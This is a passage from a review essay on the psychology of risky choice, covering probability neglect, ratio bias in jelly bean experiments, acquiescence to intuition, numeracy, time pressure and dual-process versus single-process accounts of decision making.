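Suter and colleagues found that prospect theory best described the choices of 95% of these students on the money problems. On the drug problems, prospect theory best described 29% and minimax 31%, and neither predicted the choices of the remaining 40% better than chance. Pachur and colleagues had put 76% of students in the minimax group in their third experiment, but they compared minimax only with an exact calculation of expected value. Pure probability neglect is therefore probably less common than those earlier figures suggest.

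Suter and colleagues also tested a model by Mukherjee that treats each person's valuation as a weighted mixture of two systems. One responds only to the outcomes, and the other calculates expected value. The system that ignores probabilities received an average weight of 0.20 for money and 0.44 for side effects, as a dual-process theorist would expect. But the model described the choices no better than prospect theory and minimax, and it failed to explain the choices of just as many people.

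### Taking away the time to think

Ignoring probabilities also saves effort, and people made fewer clicks on the drug problems. Strong feelings may take up working memory that people would otherwise use to weigh the options. If so, time pressure should leave them with even less capacity and widen the affect gap.

Philips and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 153 introductory psychology students in Belgium. Each student priced the 12 side effects, made 30 choices between drugs and 30 matching choices between losses of money, and then rated how upset each outcome would make them. The researchers told 80 students to choose as fast as possible and the other 73 to take their time.

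The researchers compared an expected value rule with a rule that ignores probability and selects the option whose possible outcome the student had rated as less upsetting. They call the second rule the affect heuristic, though here it is a rule for making choices rather than for judging risks and benefits.

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per choice | 4.8 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
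| Better expected value chosen, money | about 81% | about 79% |
| Better expected value chosen, side effects | about 64% | about 65% |
| Students who fitted expected value best, money | 65 of 73 | 65 of 80 |
| Students who fitted the outcome-only rule best, side effects | 45 of 73 | 49 of 80 |

The affect gap appeared in both groups, and time pressure did not widen it. If anything, the difference in expected value choices shrank, from about 17 percentage points to about 14. This change was statistically significant, but not when the researchers left out problems in which one option was better on both outcome and probability. The difference in willingness to take risks also shrank slightly. For side effects, about 61% of students fitted the outcome-only rule both with and without time pressure.

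Philips and colleagues conclude that limited mental capacity does not cause the gap, and that giving people ample time will not close it. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the time pressure in the experiment was mild. The hurried students set their own pace, reported no more stress than the others, and did not clearly abandon expected value even in choices about money, whereas people under time pressure in earlier experiments had. The second conclusion goes further than the data. The unhurried students typically took less than five seconds over a choice, so the experiment compared three seconds of thought with five. It did not test whether people would do better with much longer, such as a patient who spends an evening with the leaflet.

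Without time pressure, students spent less time on the drugs than on the money, apparently because they already had an answer they were content with. Evans and Stanovich's account would predict this, since it holds that people keep their first answer unless something prompts them to question it. The experiment counts against a simpler dual-process view, in which people weigh the probabilities whenever they have time.

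Philips and colleagues suggest that the students may have wanted to avoid regret. Someone who gets hallucinations after choosing the drug that can cause them may blame themselves more than someone who gets a fever, even if the hallucinations were much less likely. A person trying to avoid that regret has a reason to disregard the probabilities, and would still do so with more time to decide. They call this explanation speculative. They propose presenting such choices so that people would also regret giving up a high chance of no side effects, but have not yet tested this.

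## Jelly beans and knowingly choosing the worse odds

In the side-effect experiments, nobody asked the students which drug was the better bet. A student who avoided the worst outcome may never have noticed that the probabilities favoured the other drug. To show that people act against their own calculation, researchers have to ask for both the calculation and the choice, and the calculation has to be easy enough for most people to get right. They can do this with a game of drawing beans from a bowl. The game isolates the last of the four steps at which a correction can fail, which is acting on an estimate that is already correct.

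### One bean in ten or seven in a hundred

Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, offered people choices like this one and told them the odds. Players win a dollar if they draw a red jelly bean. They can draw from a small bowl with 1 red bean out of 10, a 10 per cent chance, or from a large bowl with 7 red beans out of 100, a 7 per cent chance.

Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007) report in *Innumeracy and incentives* that 40% of people chose the worse bowl when it held 7 red beans and 61% when it held 9. Even when it held only 5, which halved the chance of winning, 23% chose it in one of the 1994 experiments and 34% in the other, according to Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009) in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*.

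The players said they knew the odds were against them, but felt they had a better chance when there were more red beans. Like the frightened driver, they had a feeling that contradicted their correct estimate, though theirs was hope rather than fear. People who made more of these poor choices also tended to report more gambling in everyday life.

The players may have been choosing for fun. With a one-dollar prize, drawing from 9 in 100 instead of 1 in 10 loses a cent on average, and drawing from 7 in 100 loses three cents. Someone who enjoys the sight of all those red beans could reasonably pay that much for it. In 1992 Kirkpatrick and Epstein offered people equal odds, 1 in 10 or 10 in 100, with a prize of 8 dollars, and charged them 10 cents to use the large bowl. Many paid, which cut the average value of their draw from 80 cents to 70. The payment alone can't show whether they were buying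 amusement or what felt like an advantage. The 1994 players' remarks favour the second explanation, since they talked about their chances and not about enjoyment.

### Counting the winners and forgetting the rest

Denes-Raj and Epstein had predicted the result from Epstein's theory of parallel experiential and rational systems. The experiential system responds more to the number of red beans than to the ratio, because seven beans are easier to picture than 7 per cent. A player can therefore know that the small bowl is better and still feel drawn to the large one. Psychologists call this preference the ratio bias.

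In *How People Make Decisions That Involve Risk*, Reyna (2004) explained such errors differently, using a theory of memory and reasoning called fuzzy-trace theory. According to the theory, people store information both verbatim, such as "7 in 100", and as gist, a rough sense of what the information means, such as "probably won't win". The verbatim form fades quickly. People can reason with either form, but they mostly use the gist.

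Proportions cause particular trouble because they compare a part with a whole that contains it. The red beans are also among the hundred beans, and people who think about the part tend to lose track of the whole. Reyna calls this denominator neglect. Suppose there are fifteen plastic tokens, ten blue and five red. When asked whether a token is more likely to be blue or plastic, children as old as ten say blue, and adults take a long time to answer. The children accept in other contexts that a class has at least as many members as any part of it, but they don't apply the principle here.

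The same neglect can distort judgements of danger. In one of Reyna's examples, a playground has had 20 accidents on the slides and 5 on the swings, and people conclude that the slides are more dangerous, although more children play on them. If 400 children had used the slides and 50 the swings, the accident rate would be 5 per cent on the slides and 10 per cent on the swings, making the swings twice as dangerous.

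Reyna attributes these mistakes to interference between overlapping classes rather than to poor logic or limited working memory. In the studies Reyna cites, how well people remembered a problem's details was unrelated to how well they reasoned about it. This finding fits poorly with Evans and Stanovich's definition of deliberation by its use of working memory.

The two theories also disagree about the value of intuition. Reyna considers gist-based intuition the most advanced form of reasoning, which people develop as they grow up and gain expertise. When Reyna's group studied how doctors decide whether to admit patients with chest pain, expert cardiologists used fewer kinds of information than less experienced doctors. They also used it more crudely, sorting patients by whether or not they were at risk of an imminent heart attack.

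Good intuition doesn't require exact figures either. Suppose a surgeon tells two patients that an operation would prevent a 22 per cent risk of stroke but carries a 2 per cent risk of death. One later remembers the risk of death as 5 per cent and the other as zero. The first is off by three percentage points and the second by only two, but Reyna regards the second mistake as worse because that patient no longer understands that the operation could kill them. In a study of real patients, many misremembered the numbers but still knew that going without surgery was the riskier option.

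Epstein's account fits the jelly bean players' remarks better, since someone who ignored the denominators would be more likely to misjudge the odds than to know them. Denominator neglect better explains why some people misjudge the risk of slides and swings, because their estimate itself is wrong.

### Noticing an error without correcting it

People who knowingly chose the worse odds in the jelly bean task pose a problem for the default account of intuition and deliberation. Its proponents have often assumed that people correct the errors they notice, so errors persist because people fail to notice them.

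Risen (2015), in *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, challenged this assumption with the example of superstition, which is common even among intelligent and emotionally stable adults. Risen and Nussbaum (2015) explained in a newspaper article, *Believing What You Don't Believe*, that people can recognise that a superstitious belief is impossible and still act on it. Risen concluded that detecting an error and correcting it are separate steps, and called it acquiescence when people detect an error but don't correct it.

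In *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, Walco and Risen (2017) say that to show acquiescence, people must have a faulty intuition, acknowledge that it is irrational, and follow it anyway. They tested this with marbles, envelopes, blackjack and American football, and had described the first three designs in a 2016 poster.

In the marble experiment, 201 people chose between a tray with 10 red marbles in 100 and a tray with 1 red marble in 9, for a chance to win 3 dollars. The small tray had slightly better odds, 11 per cent against 10. People also said which tray their gut feeling favoured and which they should choose on reason alone. A control group faced the same odds, but each of their trays held a single red marble, so the number of winners could not mislead them. Among the 190 people who identified the better tray, those who saw ten red marbles chose the worse tray somewhat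 more often than the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Walco and Risen called this result only suggestive, and it was the weakest evidence even though this experiment was the most like the original bean game.

The envelope experiment was more convincing. One of three envelopes contained 5 dollars. People picked one, wrote their name on it, and could then exchange it for both of the others. Keeping it gave them a one in three chance, worth $1.67 on average, and exchanging it gave them two in three, worth $3.33. A control group chose between one envelope and two. Even among people who knew that two envelopes were better, those who had already picked one chose the single envelope more often than the control group did (p = 0.025). The mistake cost them far more than the few cents at stake with the marbles. However, they may have been avoiding the regret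 of giving away an envelope with their name on it and then finding that it held the money.

In the football experiment, 400 people online decided, in the role of a coach, whether to punt (kick the ball away to the other team) or keep the ball and try for the yards they needed. The figures they saw favoured keeping it. Of the 205 people in the experimental condition, 81 felt that punting was better but recognised that the figures favoured keeping the ball. Over half of those 81, about a fifth of everyone in the condition, punted anyway. Across all four experiments, between 30% and just over 50% of people with a faulty intuition went along with it, according to the Association for Psychological Science in *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*.

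These experiments are good evidence that noticing a conflict isn't enough to resolve it. They show less clearly what people believed when they chose. The wording "based only on reason" invites a textbook answer, which people can give while doubting that it applies to their case. Walco has suggested that acquiescence may be more likely when people can tell themselves that their situation is an exception. A coach who thinks this game is an exception accepts the general figure but not as the estimate for it, and so has failed at the third step, not the fourth. It was similarly unclear what the volunteers believed when they still sweated at a snake after hearing that the shocks were over.

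Other researchers have since found the same pattern. *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition* reports four studies in which people gave three answers to each problem, so that they could return to their first intuition after acknowledging the rational answer. In every study, some people did so, though how often depended partly on the task and on people's cognitive reflection scores.

### When skill with numbers helps and when it misleads

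If people are drawn to the large bowl because they respond to counts more readily than to proportions, those who are good with proportions should resist it better. Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues tested this in *Numeracy and decision making* (2006) with 100 students who had answered 11 questions about probability. When offered 1 red bean in 10 or 9 in 100, 33% of the less numerate students chose the worse odds, compared with 5% of the more numerate (Jarrett, *Reasons to do your maths homework*, 2006). General intelligence did not explain the difference.

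Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, found a similar gap. After a series of imaginary draws, 170 students chose between a small tray with a 10% chance of winning a real candy bar and a large tray with a 9% chance. The worse tray was chosen by 48% of the less numerate students and 27% of the more numerate. In the imaginary draws, numeracy predicted accuracy only when the tray with more red marbles was the wrong choice.

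Students who took longer over those draws also did better, as we would expect if deliberation helps. But nobody assigned them to take longer, and on the first misleading draw, decision time did not predict whether they chose correctly.

Another of Peters's experiments used a bet that Slovic and colleagues had devised, in which people rated one of two versions:

| | Standard bet | Bet with a small loss |
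|---|---|---|
| 7 chances in 36 | Win 9 dollars | Win 9 dollars |
| 29 chances in 36 | Win nothing | Lose 5 cents |
| Expected value | $1.75 | $1.71 |
| Average attractiveness in the original study, from 0 to 20 | 9.4 | 14.9 |

The second bet is worse, since it offers the same chance of winning the same prize but adds a possible loss. Yet people who saw it found it much more attractive than other people found the standard bet. Slovic's group proposed that 9 dollars arouses little feeling on its own because people have nothing to compare it with, so they focus on the low chance of winning. Next to a loss of 5 cents, they suggested, 9 dollars feels like a very good prize.

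Peters and colleagues found that this effect depended on numeracy. The less numerate students rated the two bets about equally, while the more numerate rated the one with the loss as substantially better, according to the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale. Peters and colleagues proposed that numerate people draw stronger and more precise feelings from numbers and from comparisons between them. With the beans, comparing 10 per cent with 9 per cent helps them by giving them a clear sense of which jar is better. With the bet, comparing 9 dollars with 5 cents gives them a good feeling unrelated to the bet's value, and people who don't make the comparison don't get that misleading feeling.

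So numeracy helps people overrule their feelings, but it also changes which feelings they have, and can make those feelings more or less accurate. Training does not seem to protect people from this, since *The loss-bet paradox* reports the same effect in accountants and actuaries. It also reports that numerate members of the public were more likely than less numerate ones to rate the worse bet as better.

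It is disputed whether their feelings are mistaken. McKenzie and Sher (2020), in *Gamble evaluation and evoked reference sets*, pointed out that anyone rating a single bet has to compare it with something. A bet with no possible loss brings to mind other bets that can only win, and a modest chance of 9 dollars is unimpressive among those. A bet that can lose money brings to mind others that can, and 5 cents is about as small as such losses get. A rating of 14.9 might therefore mean "very good for a bet of this kind", just as a woman of five foot seven can be tall and a man of the same height short. This explains why people in earlier research rated the bet much higher when the second outcome was "lose nothing" instead of "win nothing", although the two are identical. That finding is difficult to reconcile with Slovic's account.

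Slovic and colleagues found that adding the loss also changed people's choices between the bet and a sum of money, which it should not do if it affected only how they use a rating scale. When the alternative was 2 dollars for certain, 33% preferred the standard bet and 61% preferred the bet with the loss. But in four such experiments by Slovic and others, the effect was significant only in the two that offered 2 dollars or 2 pounds, and not in the two that offered twice as much. McKenzie and Sher's five experiments found large effects on ratings and less reliable effects on choices and on what people would pay. The numerate students' ratings are therefore better evidence that numbers can mislead people's feelings than that numbers lead people to make bad bets.

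### Carelessness and larger prizes

In the original bean experiments, the large bowl was never the better choice, so people who chose at random would have seemed to prefer it about half the time. To correct for this, Dale and colleagues gave students 300 choices on a computer between an urn of 10 marbles and an urn of 100, with the large urn sometimes worse and sometimes better. The students chose wrongly 41% of the time when the small urn was better and about 25% of the time when the large urn was better. Carelessness alone would have made these figures equal, so the data do show a bias toward the large urn, but much of the 41% could be ordinary error.

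Some students received 10 cents for every red marble they drew. Payment made them somewhat more accurate when it began or ended halfway through a session, but it did not reduce their bias towards the large urn. The incentive was weak, since a student who always chose correctly could expect to earn only 30 cents more over the session than one who chose at random.

Lefebvre and colleagues offered larger prizes than earlier studies had. They also suspected that earlier participants had been trying to please the experimenter, who often watched them choose and in some studies told them to follow their gut feeling. In their first experiment, 166 students in Rotterdam chose anonymously, and some could win 80 euros. Only 23% chose the large urn when it had 9 red balls in 100. Any one choice was very unlikely to be paid out, so in a second experiment, 78 students in Lyon each played one of their 25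 choices for real, with prizes between 2 and 120 euros.

| Experiment | Prize | Chose the large container when it was worse | Chose the small container when it was worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denes-Raj and Epstein, 9 in 100 | $1 or $5 | 61% and 54% | Not tested |
| Dale and colleagues, all rounds | 0 to 10 cents | 41% | 25% |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, Rotterdam, 9 in 100 | None or €80 | 23% | Not tested |
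| Lefebvre and colleagues, Lyon, all choices | €2 to €120 | 7% | 10% |
| Corser and colleagues, 9 in 100 | Candy bar | 37% | Not tested in the real draw |

Students in Lyon made the supposedly intuitive mistake no more often than the opposite one, and Lefebvre and colleagues concluded that the ratio bias is an artefact of poor methods. This is the most serious challenge to the bean experiments. But money may not be why the bias disappeared. Multiplying the prizes by ten made no difference in Lyon, and in Rotterdam the chance of a prize had no detectable effect either. The Lyon students came from engineering and business schools and were probably good with numbers, and their error rate of 7% is close to the 5% that Peters and colleagues found among numerate students. They also read about the urns without seeing them, and Epstein's explanation depends on how concrete the winning beans are.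 Lefebvre and colleagues reply that other researchers have found a large bias without showing any beans. A fair test would offer substantial prizes to people with a wide range of numeracy, with the beans in front of them.

### Do winning beans tell us about danger?

A player who draws a white jelly bean misses a prize but comes to no harm, so studies that ask people to rate health risks are more relevant to judgements of danger. In 1997 Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people judged cancer riskier when told that it kills 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told that it kills 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment about a drug in which 5 of 100 treated patients died, compared with 80 of 800 untreated ones. The drug halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, but someone who compares 5 deaths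 with 80 will think it did far more. Among the less numerate participants, 71% overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of the more numerate.

Denominator neglect therefore affects how people judge serious risks. But these people misjudged the risk, whereas the jelly bean players knew which odds were better and still chose the worse ones.

Reyna also found denominator neglect in public policy. In 2003, the Institute of Medicine and two American states recommended suspending smallpox vaccination after 17 of about 25,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 1 in 1,500, had heart problems. The officials may have neglected the denominator, but we can't tell from the figure alone. If they thought a smallpox outbreak was very unlikely, even a small risk from the vaccine could outweigh its benefit.

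Lefebvre and colleagues let students insure their 5-euro attendance fee against a small chance of loss. The amount students paid exceeded the expected loss by slightly more when the risk was 423 in 10,000 than when it was 59 in 1,000, which looks like ratio bias with a real loss at stake. However, about half the students never changed their answer as the price rose, and most of those bought the insurance at every price offered, so the experiment could not measure the most they would pay. Among the students who did change their answer, the difference disappeared.

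Denes-Raj and Epstein also ran a version of their game in which drawing a red bean lost the player a dollar. The large bowl, with 7 red beans in 100, was now the safer choice, even though it held seven red beans and the small bowl only one. The number of red beans again swayed people toward the worse odds, though less than when they were playing to win. Losing a dollar, the worst possible outcome, is unlikely to have frightened anyone.

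## Gambles answered first in haste and then with thought

Choosing the bowl with the better odds doesn't show that a jelly bean player resisted a tempting wrong answer. On the usual dual-process view, the large bowl appeals to nearly everyone at first, and only people who stop to compare 10 per cent with 7 per cent overcome that appeal. But some players may have preferred the small bowl as soon as they read the numbers, and they would make the same final choice.

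The usual view assumes that people have to deliberate to weigh a probability against an outcome. That weighing can feel like work. In three experiments with 199 people in total, da Silva Castanheira et al. (2026) found that people rated choices between risky options as more demanding when the expected values were close together, and preferred the less demanding choices. But a close choice may feel hard whether or not someone deliberates. Researchers therefore have to see what people choose without deliberating to test whether they need to.

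### Asking the same question twice

In the two-response method, which Thompson, Turner and Pennycook described in 2011, people answer each problem twice. They first give whatever answer comes to mind, under time pressure and often while doing a memory task that ties up working memory. Then they see the problem again and can think for as long as they like.

*Adieu Bias* studied reasoning among French speakers, who answered each problem twice. Before each problem, they briefly saw a grid of nine squares, four of them containing dots, and had to memorise the pattern. They then had three seconds to answer, which pretests had shown was about the time needed to read the problem, move the mouse and click. Next, they tried to pick the pattern out of four options, and then answered the problem again with no time limit and nothing to remember.

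The important measure is how often people change their answer. In a hypothetical example, people who have had time to think accept a favourable gamble 35 times in 100. If they had refused it in haste on 30 of those 35 occasions, deliberation produced most of the acceptances. If they had refused it on only 7, they had already made four-fifths of the acceptances before they had time to deliberate.

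De Neys reviewed studies that used the method on classic reasoning problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. People who gave the correct answer after thinking had often given it in haste as well. Similarly, in moral dilemmas, people who accepted killing one person to save five after thinking had typically accepted it in their hurried answer.

### A gamble worth one dollar

Voudouri, Białek and De Neys (2024), in *Fast & slow decisions under risk*, applied the method to money. Their example is a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of winning 100 dollars and a 90 per cent chance of losing 10. Its expected value is positive:

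0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = +1 dollar

Most people would turn down a gamble that would on average win them 1,000 dollars and lose them 900 over a hundred plays, if they would probably lose any single play. Psychologists attribute such refusals to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. According to the dual-process accounts that Voudouri and colleagues set out to test, people have to deliberate to overcome this tendency and take expected value into account.

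Participants chose between a risky option with the better expected value and a safe option that appealed to loss aversion. They chose first under time pressure and with a memory task, then again with unlimited time. On most trials they took the safe option both times. When they chose the risky option after thinking, they had usually chosen it the first time too.

Chance doesn't explain this pattern. Most of the hurried choices were safe, so if people's two choices had been unrelated, most of those who ended up gambling would have refused at first. A taste for gambling might explain it. The risky option also had the better expected value, so someone who enjoys betting would take it both times without weighing the options.

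The participants' confidence is better evidence that they were sensitive to expected value. People who made the safe choice were often less confident in it, even when they answered in haste, and Voudouri and colleagues infer that they sensed the value of the gamble they were refusing. If so, they noticed a conflict without stopping to calculate, whereas according to default accounts people usually miss it. But their doubts could also have come from the thought of winning 100 dollars. To link the doubts to expected value, a study would need to show that they grow when the chance of winning rises and the prize stays the same.

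Refusing the gamble is also not clearly a mistake. If a person gives losses λ times the weight of gains, the gamble is worth 10 − 9λ dollars to them, which is negative once λ exceeds about 1.11. Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, estimated λ at about 1.4 for a group of Austrian students. At that weight the gamble is worth −$2.60, and a student should refuse it however long they deliberate. People who refused both times may therefore have failed to deliberate or simply reported the same preference twice.

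### Is any answer reserved for deliberation?

De Neys uses results like these to argue against an assumption he calls exclusivity, which is that when intuition and deliberation point to different answers, one of those answers can come only from deliberation. In the conflicts psychologists study, such as the choice between nine red marbles in a hundred and one in ten, this assumption implies that people cannot reach the sound answer without effort.

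Evidence supported the assumption. People who give the supposedly deliberate answer tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and time pressure or a memory task often makes that answer less common. But the effects are small. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which limiting deliberation with such constraints reduced accuracy on a range of reasoning problems from 62% to about 52%.

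He also cites experiments on people who get such problems wrong. Researchers give them the usual marble problem and a control version in which the large tray holds 11 red marbles in 100, so it has both more red marbles and better odds. If these people responded only to the number of red marbles, both problems should feel equally easy. In most studies they were slower and less confident on the problem they got wrong, and this was still true when they had little time and had to remember a pattern.

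A defender of exclusivity can reply that people deliberated a little in the time they had. De Neys admits that no experiment can exclude this, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. So he adds an argument that doesn't depend on timing.

De Neys proposes that sound and biased intuitions compete from the start. His reasoning is that if only deliberation could work out that a flight is safe, it would be hard to explain what makes a frightened traveller start deliberating. The traveller can't be reacting to a conflict between the fear and the calculation, because they haven't done the calculation yet. One proposed solution is that people constantly deliberate a little, enough to detect the conflict. But if a little deliberation is enough to produce the sound answer, that answer didn't require much effort in the first place. Another is that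 a third system compares the outputs of the other two, but it would have nothing to compare until deliberation had produced an output. Or people might deliberate fully all the time, but then they would lose the advantage of fast judgements.

This is a good argument about people reasoning alone, but other people prompt many corrections of judgements about danger. A doctor quotes a figure, or a friend points out how rarely airliners crash. De Neys accepts that such prompts can start deliberation without any inner conflict. He also accepts that exclusivity holds in unfamiliar matters, where people have had no practice and have no intuitive answer. Most adults have handled small sums of money since childhood, but far fewer have had any practice with a risk of 1 in 100,000, so a sound intuition about a ten-dollar bet doesn't imply a sound one about a rare disease.

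Exclusivity also has fewer defenders now. De Neys reports that Evans and Stanovich have both given it up in recent work, although Stanovich and a colleague reply that they had done so by 2000.

### Threats as a possible exception

March, Olson and Gaertner (2023) replied to De Neys in *Automatic threat processing shows evidence of exclusivity*, arguing that he had looked at too narrow a range of psychology. They hold that the brain evolved machinery that prioritizes immediate threats to survival over everything else, including things that are merely unpleasant.

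March and colleagues showed people four kinds of pictures: threatening (snarling predators, gunmen), negative but harmless (faeces, wounded animals), positive (puppies, babies) and neutral (doorknobs, cups). People found the threatening pictures faster, looked at them first more often, and blinked harder when startled while viewing them. These reactions came within 200 to 1,000 milliseconds. In three later experiments, the pictures appeared for only 15 to 21 milliseconds, too briefly for people to describe them. The threatening ones still produced more sweating, stronger blinks and more negative evaluations afterwards. The researchers point out that nobody could have reasoned their way to these reactions.

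De Neys agreed, but replied that this was a different claim. He had argued that intuition can produce the answers usually credited to deliberation. March and colleagues had shown that a fast process can do something deliberation can't, which he had never denied. He is right about the logic, and the two claims are compatible. (The reactions to gunmen also make these experiments weaker evidence for an evolved response than for a fast one, since people can only have learned what a gun does.)

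The reply matters more as a warning against generalising from bets to dangers. March and colleagues note that people need several seconds to understand a problem about marbles, by which time they may already be deliberating. A person who meets a snarling dog reacts within one second, whereas the people in *Adieu Bias* had three seconds to give their supposedly intuitive answer. Two-response experiments with money therefore miss the earliest reaction. They also record only choices and confidence, so they provide little evidence about whether people can stop feeling afraid.

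### Making people wait

Most researchers who study fast and slow choices hurry one group and compare it with another, rather than asking the same people twice. Kirchler and colleagues did this with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria, who chose between a certain amount and an even chance of a larger amount or nothing. In Sweden, one choice was between 40 kronor for certain and a 50 per cent chance of 100. Other choices offered the same options as losses, which came out of the participants' attendance fee. Some people had at most 7 seconds to decide, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds, depending on the experiment, before answering.

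Across all four experiments, people under time pressure took the gamble for gains 61% of the time, compared with 67% for people who had to wait. For losses, people under time pressure took it more often than those who waited, 53% compared with 46%. The gamble usually had the better expected value for gains and the worse expected value for losses, so both differences suggest that slower choices followed expected value a little more closely. The difference for losses was significant in each experiment, but the difference for gains was less reliable and disappeared in the last one.

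That last experiment, with 606 students in Innsbruck, added a group with no time limit and no compulsory wait. It also included a version of the jelly bean game:

| | At most 7 seconds | No constraint | At least 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble, gains | 60% | 64% | 59% |
| Took the gamble, losses | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| Took the gamble, possible gain and possible loss | 52% | 49% | 49% |
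| Chose the larger jelly bean bowl | 34% | 28% | 18% |

For losses, students with no time constraint gambled exactly as often as students in a hurry, and only a compulsory wait changed how often they gambled. The jelly bean results are similar. More people chose the larger bowl under time pressure, but the increase could easily be due to chance, whereas a compulsory wait cut the share choosing it from 28% to 18%. So deliberation can correct a choice about odds, but people who are free to deliberate often don't deliberate enough.

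This makes two-response experiments harder to interpret, because some people given unlimited time may repeat their first answer without thinking again. More of Voudouri and colleagues' participants might have changed their answer if they had been made to wait 20 seconds before giving the second one. However, time had no detectable effect in Innsbruck on the gambles most like theirs, which had both a possible gain and a possible loss. About half the students in every group accepted them. That is what we would expect if loss aversion in such bets is a preference that survives reflection.

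The effect on losses is not settled either. Kirchler and colleagues report that two smaller experiments by Kocher and colleagues, with 176 and 95 people, found that time pressure reduced gambling for losses, had no effect for gains and increased loss aversion. Those experiments allowed only 4 seconds and compared hurried people with unconstrained ones, so they could not have detected an effect of waiting, but that does not explain why their result went in the opposite direction. Hurrying people in the side-effect experiments also did not make them neglect probabilities more.

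### A taste for risk or more mistakes?

One reason for such disagreements is that people make more careless mistakes when they are in a hurry. In Kirchler and colleagues' experiments, 17% to 29% of hurried people contradicted themselves, for example by refusing a gamble when the guaranteed alternative was 35 kronor but accepting it when the alternative was 40. Among people who had to wait, 3% to 15% did so.

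Mistakes can look like a change in attitude to risk. *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2021) gives the example of people who choose the riskier of two gambles 40% of the time. If time pressure raises this to 45%, they may have become bolder, or they may be making more careless errors, which would push the figure towards 50%. Such errors can also inflate the jelly bean bias.

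To separate these possibilities, Olschewski and Rieskamp used a model with one number for a person's attitude to risk and another for their consistency. The utility of an option is

U = EV + β × SD

where EV is its expected value and SD is the standard deviation of its outcomes, a measure of how far they spread. A negative β means that the person dislikes risk. The probability of choosing option y over option x is then

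P(y) = Φ((U(y) − U(x)) / θ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. The larger θ is, the less consistently the person chooses the option they prefer.

Someone chooses between 4 francs for certain and an even chance of 10 francs or nothing. The gamble has an expected value of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. If their β is −0.4, the gamble's utility is 5 − 2 = 3, so they prefer the certain 4 francs. If θ is 2, they take the gamble 31% of the time. If time pressure raises θ to 4, they take it 40% of the time, although their attitude to risk is the same.

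In the first of two experiments, 43 current and former students in Basel saw the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, with 30 seconds to decide in one block and 2 seconds in the other. The shorter limit was severe, since people in a pretest had needed a median of 1.8 seconds to say which of two certain amounts was larger. Across both experiments, time pressure led to more risky choices. In the models, less consistent choice explained this increase, and attitudes to risk showed no systematic change. Slightly more people also seemed to use simple rules under pressure, such as comparing only the worst outcomes.

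Mistakes alone can't explain all of Kirchler and colleagues' results. In the American experiment, people who had to wait gambled on losses 54% of the time, while hurried people did so 63% of the time, which is further from 50%. When they estimated mistakes and attitudes separately, the difference in attitude to losses remained in all four experiments, but the difference for gains was significant in only one. These findings are easier to reconcile with Olschewski and Rieskamp's if the compulsory wait changed attitudes and the time limit mostly caused mistakes. Olschewski and Rieskamp gave their unhurried participants up to 30 seconds but let them answer as soon as they liked.

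### What people look at first

Time pressure also makes people more sensitive to wording. Suppose someone receives 60 points and can either gamble, with a 30 per cent chance of keeping them all and a 70 per cent chance of losing them all, or take a certain option. The experimenter can describe the certain option as "keep 18 points" or "lose 42 points". Both leave the person with 18 points, which is also the gamble's expected value (0.3 × 60). Yet people gamble more often when they read the "lose" version, which psychologists call a framing effect. Neither choice is a mistake in itself, but a preference that depends on the wording is hard to defend.

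*Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* reports that framing effects grew under time pressure, with both imaginary and real stakes. The paper presents this as support for the dual-process account, in which a fast emotional system reacts to the word "lose" and a slower one corrects that reaction if there is time.

In *Time to Pay Attention?*, Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021) repeated the experiment while tracking people's eyes. They analysed data from 40 students, who chose between such options sometimes at their own pace and sometimes within one second. Both options appeared as pie charts, with one shade of grey for points kept and another for points lost.

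Under time pressure, the students were much more likely to look first at whatever signalled a reward, and they often decided before looking at everything. Together these changes made the framing effect larger, perhaps because of how the screen displayed the options. When the certain option read "lose 42", its whole chart was shaded as a loss, and the only slice showing points to keep was in the gamble. A student who looked for rewards first would look at the gamble, and might choose it before considering the certain option. When the certain option read "keep 18", its whole chart showed a reward, so the same habit favoured the safe choice.

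Looking for rewards first is sensible when there is only one second to look. If Roberts and colleagues are right, the hurried students were choosing on partial information rather than being overcome by a feeling they lacked time to correct. A dual-process theorist could answer that a quick feeling draws the eyes to the reward, and eye tracking can't rule that out. But the experiment does undermine the common practice of inferring, from a bias that grows under time pressure, that emotion caused the bias or that deliberation normally restrains it.

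### One model for quick and slow choices

In another reply to De Neys, David Melnikoff and John Bargh sided with psychologists who doubt that there are two kinds of process. They argued that the puzzle of what switches deliberation on arises only because theorists assume there are two systems. They prefer models in which people learn from experience how much effort is worth making in each kind of situation. In these models, someone who has often regretted their first hunch about money will think longer next time, without a second system having to detect a conflict first.

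Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested whether a single process could explain both kinds of decision. They asked 128 people to choose the better of two stocks 60 times, using predictions from four experts. Each expert rated each stock as good or bad, and people could see how often that expert had been right before, for example 80 times in 100. The researchers told 67 people to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to decide consciously and take their time.

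They compared several models of how people might combine the predictions. In one, people calculate step by step, multiplying each prediction by a weight for the expert's accuracy and adding up the results. Two others are shortcuts, in which people either follow the best expert who distinguishes between the stocks or count the favourable predictions. The last is a network of the kind Glöckner has long defended. Experts and stocks are points in the network, and each passes activation to the points it is connected to. A favourable prediction strengthens a stock, the two stocks suppress each other, and a stock that is gaining strength makes the experts who favour it count for more. Activation circulates until the network settles with one stock ahead.

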